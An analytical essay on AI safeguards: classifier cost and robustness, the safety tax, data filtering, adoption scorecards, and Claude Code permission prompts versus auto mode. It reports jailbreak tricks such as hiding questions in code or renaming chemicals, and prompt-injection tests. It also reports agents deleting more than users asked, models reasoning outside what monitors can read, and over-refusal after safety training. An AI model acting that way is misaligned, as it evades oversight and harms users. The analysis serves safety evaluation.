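### The cheaper successor

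A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the system and reduce the compute it needed. Attackers had got past the original pair of classifiers by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, caught more of these attacks but took 50% more compute to run.

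The solution was to add a first stage that screens every exchange using little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive check. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute.

| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
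|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be even lower.

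It is easy to misread the 3.5. It is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost and not of the main model's. If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 study, the new system adds about 0.8%. (This is rough, because the older systems in the two papers were not identical.)

The improvement in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older kind of system, which makes the new system's 0.05% a fall of about a third. They instead compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the new system look almost eight times better. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

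There is only weak evidence that the final system is stronger, but much better evidence that it saves computing. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. Because they found only one, the 95% confidence interval for the final system runs up to about 28 per million, which is worse than the older pair's rate of about 19 per million.

### What safety training does to reasoning

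Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. The team trained s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with example answers. In one version, DirectRefusal, each answer was a short stock thought followed by a refusal, while in the other, SafeChain, the answers contained long reasoning.

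| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. DirectRefusal training took about 10 minutes on eight powerful chips, compared with about 15 minutes for SafeChain. A developer who compared only training time would choose DirectRefusal, even though it did far more damage to the model's capability.

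Safety training can also make a model less capable without making it safer. Huang and colleagues repeated the SafeChain training on another reasoning model, LIMO-32B. Its score on GPQA fell by 8 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

"Safety Tax" concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable, but its training data contained only harmful questions, and later work suggests that much of the loss in reasoning came from the data. Xie and colleagues suspected that models suffer when they learn from text that another model wrote, so they had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. On a 7-billion-parameter relative of s1.1-32B, ordinary DirectRefusal training cut the average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%.

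The safety score dropped from 99.5% to 96.3%, so the share of unsafe answers rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. Rewriting also helped much less with STAR-1, a more carefully built set of safety examples, where it raised the reasoning score by only 3.4 points.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own answers during training while a frozen copy of the same model, which had been told to be safe, corrected it token by token. They tried this on five models. The average reasoning score of the largest Qwen model rose from 84.0% to 86.6%, and that of a DeepSeek model of similar size fell only from 73.0% to 71.8%.

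All of the rise came from two coding tests, and the Qwen model did slightly worse on the three maths and science tests. More importantly, all five models refused more harmless requests after the training. On one set of harmless prompts, their refusal rates rose from at most 0.5% to between 8% and 21%. The worst was a small Qwen model, which went from 0% to 20.8% while its reasoning score rose slightly. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as lost reasoning only, so by that definition this model has none, even though it now refuses about a fifth of these harmless prompts.

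### Filtering the training data

A developer that filters training data pays most of the cost once, before the model exists. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons in two stages. A program searched for documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

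That share should be smaller for bigger models. A model with ten times as many parameters takes roughly ten times as much computing to train on the same text, but filtering the text takes no more computing than before.

Measuring the loss of capability was harder because there was no "before" model to test, so the researchers had to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, on the same amount of text. They saw no loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on biological text, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defences withstood.

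The filter removed a lot of harmless text. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier to review flagged documents in the final stage reduced the share removed to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of them as acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter so that little dangerous text would remain, but they warn that losing so much data could affect a model in ways standard tests miss. Their models were also small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots.

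Filtering can also cause delays. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. They add that when companies publish documents about their models, they often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing this took. Outsiders therefore can't work out what filtering costs for most commercial models.

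One-off and recurring costs are hard to compare as percentages. If a company spends $100 million on training a model and $100 million a year on running it, filtering would cost $830,000 once at the rates above. The 2025 classifiers would cost $23.7 million a year, and the 2026 version roughly $800,000 a year.

### Confining the expensive check to a few actions

Leike's worry about losing customers to less careful rivals is strongest if a company has to apply a costly measure to everything. Suppose the company instead handles the most dangerous 0.1% of actions with a method that costs 100 times as much as usual, and leaves the rest alone:

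added cost = share of actions checked × (cost multiple − 1) = 0.001 × 99 ≈ 10%

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the company already knows which actions are dangerous. In practice it has to guess, and it will check some harmless actions too. Say a screening tool catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Because harmless actions are so common, the company now checks about 1.1% of all actions instead of 0.1%, and the added cost is about 108%. The tool also misses a tenth of the dangerous actions, which get no extra protection.

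The probe in Anthropic's two-stage classifier passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%, so it escalated about 110 exchanges for every one it refused. At that rate, a second check that cost 100 times as much as the exchange it examined would add more than 500% to the cost of running the model. To keep the added cost to 10%, the second check could cost at most about 1.8 times as much as the exchange. That is enough for a small classifier, but not for a large team of expensive models checking each other's work.

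The company could escalate less traffic, but it would then miss more attacks. In the earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Attackers also try to make their requests look harmless, as with the question hidden in computer code.

Choosing which actions to check should be easier when the danger lies in what an action touches, such as a payment system, a company's main database or the code that trains the next AI model. Software can recognise these actions by the permissions they need. Companies already limit risk this way when they let only a few employees use the bank account. An AI agent could still do harm through a series of steps that each look routine, such as copying a password during an unchecked task and using it later. The argument is therefore fairly convincing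 for actions that need special permissions, but much weaker for spotting a malicious user among millions of ordinary ones.

### Techniques that improve the product

Some people argue that the best safety techniques have a negative tax, meaning they make a model more useful as well as safer. The usual example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and the method has made chatbots less toxic and much more useful.

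One objection is that this training teaches a model both to be helpful, which customers want, and to decline harmful requests, which some customers find irritating. To measure the tax from the safety part alone, researchers would have to compare a model trained for both with one trained only to be helpful. Otherwise, the gain in helpfulness could hide a positive tax from the refusals.

Sharma and colleagues made this comparison for the safety benefit. On a sample of prompts from their jailbreak contest, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model trained only to be helpful and about 14% against one also trained to be harmless. Adding both classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Many contestants had reworded their questions until they seemed almost innocent, which probably explains why so few attacks succeeded even against the helpful-only model. Most of the protection against these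 attacks came from the classifiers, which cost extra, rather than from the harmlessness training, which also improved the product.

How much a safety technique appears to reduce a model's performance also depends on what researchers measure. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. People can prefer a model's answers even when the model scores lower on tests of skills like these.

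People can also penalise only the faults they notice. A model might learn to avoid answers that look bad while still giving answers that are bad in less obvious ways, and its ratings would improve whether or not it fixed those less obvious faults.

Finally, a better product attracts more use. If a technique cuts harm per conversation by 20% but helps double the number of conversations, total harm rises by 60%. To count such a technique as a safety gain, researchers would need to show that it prevents more harm than training the same model only to be helpful.

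## Finding out which developers use a technique

A research team can measure a technique's efficacy and much of its cost on its own computers. To measure uptake, the team has to find out what other companies do, and few companies publish a full list of their safeguards. Each way of finding out suits some techniques better than others:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
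| Reading the developer's documents | Techniques that the developer chose to describe | Techniques that the developer uses but does not mention |
| Testing the product from outside | Techniques that leave a trace in the output, such as a watermark | Techniques that leave no trace, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
| Asking the company | Internal practices that outsiders cannot see | Everything at companies that do not reply |
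| Inspecting from inside | Whether a technique is running, and on which systems | Changes after the inspectors leave |

Some techniques are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, its refusal training or a separate classifier could be responsible.

### What developers write about their models

Casper and colleagues searched for safety techniques in the documents that developers publish with open-weight models. From the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads as of October on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model. These models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

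| Technique | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering tests, in which the developer retrains its own model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it becomes | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release, in which a few people get access before everyone does | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model after release | 0 of 10 |

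The six mentions of training data vary a lot. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have one to three sentences each, while IBM's Granite 3.3 has a whole section. Some developers described the data for later safety training rather than a filter on the main training data. Filtering the main data is the version that seems to survive retraining. Only gpt-oss had tampering tests, and OpenAI published a separate paper for that model.

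Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer does not use a technique. They suggest the gaps may exist because developers do not use these techniques, because developers use them without writing about them, or because effective versions do not exist yet.

A lack of effective methods is a plausible explanation for the low uptake of tamper-resistant training. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

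A developer's silence about a technique is usually some evidence that it doesn't use the technique. The more often users of a technique write about it, the stronger that evidence is. If silence were no evidence at all, uptake among the ten developers could be anywhere from 60% to 100% for data selection and from 0% to 100% for tamper-resistant training.

Suppose half of all developers use some technique, and 80% of those users mention it. A developer that doesn't mention it then has a 17% chance of using it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, divided by 0.1 + 0.5). If only 20% of users mention it, a silent developer has a 44% chance, close to the original 50%. A company that had made its model hard to retrain would probably want people to know, so the zero for tamper-resistant training probably reflects low use.

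A survey of documents can also miss safeguards that fall outside its categories. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released separate safety classifiers for their models. Casper and colleagues left these out because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a reader who took the table as a full list of these companies' safety measures would underrate all three.

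A developer's mention of a technique also doesn't show that it works. OpenAI described filtering for gpt-oss in a full paragraph, but Casper and colleagues cite later tests in which one form of filtering was ineffective on that model.

### Testing the product

Outsiders can test for some techniques without relying on the developer's word. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 popular image generators for machine-readable marking, which lets software recognise an image as AI-generated. The mark can be an invisible watermark in the pixels, a note in the file's metadata, or a digital fingerprint that software can match against a database.

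They made at least two images with each product. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student") and the other asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then examined the files with detection tools and read each product's documentation and any public code. They found marking in 19 of the 50 products (38%).

| Type of product | Tested | With marking |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated: the company runs its own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
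| Built on another company's model through a programming interface | 15 | 6 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Uses a model from elsewhere under its own brand, without naming it | 15 | 3 |

80% of the integrated products had marking, compared with 28% of the rest. Five of the 19 products with marking had it on only some of their images, and all five were outside the integrated group. Counting only products that marked images consistently would reduce the overall share from 38% to 28%.

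The study also shows how much a survey of documents can miss. Eight products had invisible watermarks, but only Google and Stability AI had disclosed theirs. The researchers found the other six with a detector for a free watermarking library, which Stability AI and Black Forest Labs build into some of their models. Some of the six app makers may not know that their images have a watermark. A company can adopt a technique by accident because its supplier switched it on.

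A product can also lose a watermark by accident. Many other products built on the same suppliers' models had no watermark that the researchers could detect. Stability AI watermarked images made on its own website, but the researchers found no watermark on images from its models' Hugging Face pages. Whether Stability AI uses watermarks therefore depends on the product, so a survey of uptake has to name the product as well as the company.

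Tests like these can miss marks. Meta says it uses an invisible watermark but has not released the tool that detects it, so outsiders cannot check. A few of the products Rijsbosch and colleagues tested had no download button, and saving an image another way may have deleted its metadata. The true share of marked products was therefore probably somewhat above 38%. Testing text would be harder still, because a text watermark is only a slight bias in the choice of words.

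The 38% is also a share of products, not of images, so a little-known app counts as much as ChatGPT. The researchers chose most of the products from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. If the ten integrated products made 80% of all images, and the marked products in each group made a share of that group's images proportional to their number, products with marking would account for about 70% of all images.

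Visible labels were rarer, appearing on images from only 9 of the 50 products (18%). Five of those products let users remove the label by ticking a box or paying for a subscription, which leaves four (8%) with a label users could not remove. Integrated companies were about as likely as the others to use a visible label (2 of 10 against 7 of 40). A company that has adopted one kind of marking has not necessarily adopted the other.

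All these figures predate the European Union AI Act's marking rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, so the study is best read as a baseline. The researchers published their detection tool, so others could repeat the study with little effort.

### Scorecards

A scorecard grades each company's conduct, usually from public documents and sometimes from a questionnaire. It covers much more than a test of one technique. But a company can raise its grade by doing more or by disclosing more, and the overall grade does not show which it did.

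In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government. The companies had promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, watermark AI-generated content, and protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question where its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

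The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate documentation. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they do it, and a company might reasonably keep its defences against theft private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A company's silence is much weaker evidence of inaction here than for watermarks, which a company can announce without much risk.

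In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measure disclosure, not safety. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 questions about what they reveal, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025.

Part of that fall may come from the index itself, because the researchers rewrote the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies they had scored before also did worse. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by only 2. Some companies had stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy its training used, but in 2025 it did not. When a company discloses less, its score can fall even if nothing has changed inside the company.

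A company's effort in reporting also affects its score. Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own reports for the index, and they scored considerably higher than the other six, whose information the researchers gathered themselves.

Comparing the index with the other surveys shows that openness is a poor predictor of whether a developer uses a particular technique. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marking at both Midjourney and xAI, which had the lowest transparency scores, at 14 each. IBM had the highest score, 95, but the document for its Granite model contained no mention of tampering tests or tamper-resistant training.

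These surveys are also less independent than they look. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the transparency index, the White House study and the survey of open-weight models, and all three rely heavily on what companies publish. If a company publishes nothing about a safeguard, all three could miss it.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

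| Company | Grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey received the four lowest scores. They averaged 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that did. These four companies may be less safe, or they may do things that the reviewers never heard about. Companies choose whether to reply, so those that do may well have more safety work to report.

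Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees the response as a good sign. He told the news site Axios that the companies had shown little interest at first and that taking part "shows that they care". But progress seems to have stalled. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies in the previous edition had answered its survey. The current figure is five of nine.

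Mistral objected to its grade, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral's models are open-weight, so businesses that use them can add safety controls that suit their needs.

This is partly fair. If a bank adds its own classifier to a Mistral model, the bank's customers are safer and Mistral's grade does not change. But the bank could equally add nothing. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and all four scored higher than Mistral. Mistral also runs its own chatbot, Le Chat, where it can choose the safeguards itself. (Le Chat was one of the products with machine-readable marking on its images.)

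According to Axios, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement, with more caution than facts that others can check, such as whether a company has published a safety framework.

One of its findings can be checked. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped these pledges, and some have made them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its safety framework.

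The weakened pledges show why a promise is poor evidence of uptake. A pledge to pause requires almost nothing of a company until its systems get close to the threshold, and these four companies changed the terms before anyone could see whether they would keep their pledges. The changes do not show that any company has removed a safeguard, and Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in the same edition.

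### Adversarial training and interpretability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the use of adversarial training as nearly universal. By contrast, interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal computations) and mathematical proofs of safety had seen little use in products.

Wide use does not make adversarial training effective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as "a standard but flawed defense". In one large competition, attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. The technique still helps somewhat, since developers' efforts have made attacks take considerably more work.

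The February description of interpretability is already out of date for Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

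Lindsey attributes the shift partly to a concern that newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If monitoring written reasoning becomes less useful, developers will have more reason to look inside the model.

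This is good evidence that Anthropic uses interpretability in production. It does not show whether other developers do, or what share of Anthropic's traffic the monitors cover.

The date of the change also depends on what counts as interpretability. Anthropic had tried its classifier probe, which also reads the model's internals, on real traffic before the February report. Someone who counts such probes as interpretability would put the first use of interpretability in production earlier.

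Developers' use of monitoring may not satisfy some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They doubt the whole approach, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A monitor reduces harm only if a person or another program acts on its warnings in time.

### Grading evidence of uptake

The best evidence would come from outsiders who can see a company's systems from within. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Until such access is common, most evidence will be weaker, and a simple scale helps to keep a promise from counting as much as a test:

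| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders with inside access saw the technique running | What Anthropic's embedded evaluators could provide |
| B | Outsiders tested the product and found the technique | The undisclosed watermarks in six image generators |
| C | The developer published details that others can examine | OpenAI's paper on tampering tests for gpt-oss |
| D | The developer said in general terms that it uses the technique | The few sentences on training data for Qwen3 |
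| E | The developer promised to use the technique | The White House commitments |

To use the scale:

1. Write the claim out in full, with the technique, the developer, the product and the date. "Anthropic uses interpretability" is too vague to check. "In December 2026, Anthropic ran production monitors based on interpretability tools" is specific enough, and Lindsey's statement earns it a D.
2. Find the original evidence behind any scorecard and grade that. If three scorecards cite the same model card, they count as one piece of evidence.
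3. Lower the grade by one step if the developer has released a new model since, because it may not have carried the technique over.
4. Record "no" only if the developer says that it does not use the technique, or if a test that should have found the technique did not. Record everything else as "unknown".
5. Report a range. The minimum is the number of developers with evidence at grade D or better, and the maximum adds all the unknowns. For data selection among the ten open-weight developers, the range is six to ten, and all the evidence for the six is the developers' own word.

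## Checking whether an adopted technique is fully applied

Surveys of uptake seldom measure how widely or how faithfully a technique is applied, so they can count it as adopted even when it does very little. In a well-known case from surgery, hospitals across a province adopted a promising technique and saw little change.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a single page of 19 checks, including confirming who the patient is and counting the sponges. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

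*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

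Ontario's hospitals then adopted the checklist and reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes for more than 200,000 procedures in the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

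One possible explanation is that teams weren't really using the checklist. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many probably weren't, whatever their hospitals reported. A nurse can tick 19 boxes in a few seconds without anyone in the room stopping to listen.

The first study may also have overestimated the checklist's effect. It had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed to the results, and the staff knew that researchers were watching.

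Ontario also had less room to improve. In the first study, the death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, while the rate at the other four fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

Death rates alone cannot show whether teams used the checklist properly. Suppose proper use cuts deaths by 47%, as the first study suggests. Ontario's fall of about 8% would then be consistent with proper use in roughly 18% of operations. But it would also be consistent with every team using the checklist properly if the checklist only cut deaths by 8%.

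To tell these apart, someone has to record what happens in the operating room. Haynes and colleagues partly did this by tracking six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so even in the study that made the checklist famous, teams using it missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients. The Ontario researchers worked from health records, which did not show how teams used the checklist.

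### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Permission prompts for AI agents can fail in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked for approval by default before doing either, so in principle a person reviewed every risky step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

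A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a user can reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to write the program, not because it is dangerous.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules approve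 any program in a language such as Python, so they restrict very little.

Some of these choices may be sensible, because bypassing the prompts on an isolated test machine risks little. Anthropic has long advised people to bypass them only in isolated environments, but it does not report how many of the bypassed sessions took place in one.

To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing.)

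The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands. Also having a tester click through prompts would have raised that to 943, so the prompts would have added almost nothing.

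The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline comes from differences between testers.

Together, the coverage and fidelity figures give a rough estimate of the prompts' overall effect. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, people stop about 10% of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10). This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. It also ignores the automatic approval rules, which would lower the figure.

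These results warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits commercially if agents can work for hours without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully.

On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should both have made the commands easier to catch. The real figure for working programmers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. But it would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier, and the study's weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

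The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic reported in an earlier post that the classifier version then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions.

### From prompts to a classifier

The classifier is part of auto mode, a setting that Anthropic first released as an optional research preview. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to turning the prompts off and warned that it might slightly increase cost and latency.

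Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which compares them with what the user asked for. Like Anthropic's newer chatbot classifiers, this classifier works in two stages, so only doubtful actions get the slower check. When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

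On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A week earlier, it had stopped charging those customers for the extra computing. Large organisations and customers who use Claude through its API still had to opt in then, although Anthropic planned to switch them later. In late October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default for individual and team customers in most of its other apps.

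The change addresses both weaknesses of the prompts. A classifier doesn't get tired, and its success rate in the study was the same in long and short sessions. Auto mode also improves coverage by suspending a user's broadest automatic approval rules, so the commands those rules would have approved now go to the classifier.

But the change may not reach the people who most need it. Users who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one were asked at most once whether they wanted to switch. Some of these users had presumably chosen to bypass the checks. Anthropic has not published how many sessions still start with the checks bypassed, which would be the most useful number for judging the change.

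Whether auto mode is an improvement also depends on what it is compared with. In its earlier post, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted while trying to be helpful, such as deleting more than the user had asked for. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

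The efficacy of review prompts is how well they work when users review carefully, and their effectiveness is how well they work when users are hurried. A classifier that performs worse than an attentive expert can still prevent more harm in practice than prompts do, because few users stay attentive through 50 prompts.

Anthropic also took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for.

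This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on important live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

Using only flagged sessions creates another problem, because Anthropic does not say how often manual and automatic sessions were flagged. If 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones were flagged, the published rates would give 63 serious cases among the manual sessions and 72 among the automatic ones. Auto mode would then have more serious harm overall, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

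Two outside companies working with Anthropic also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested auto mode with prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be about two in 2,160. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

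The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, a fall of more than two-thirds. (OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.)

### Traffic that never reaches the safeguard

A classifier that works as designed still can't block requests it isn't run on. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

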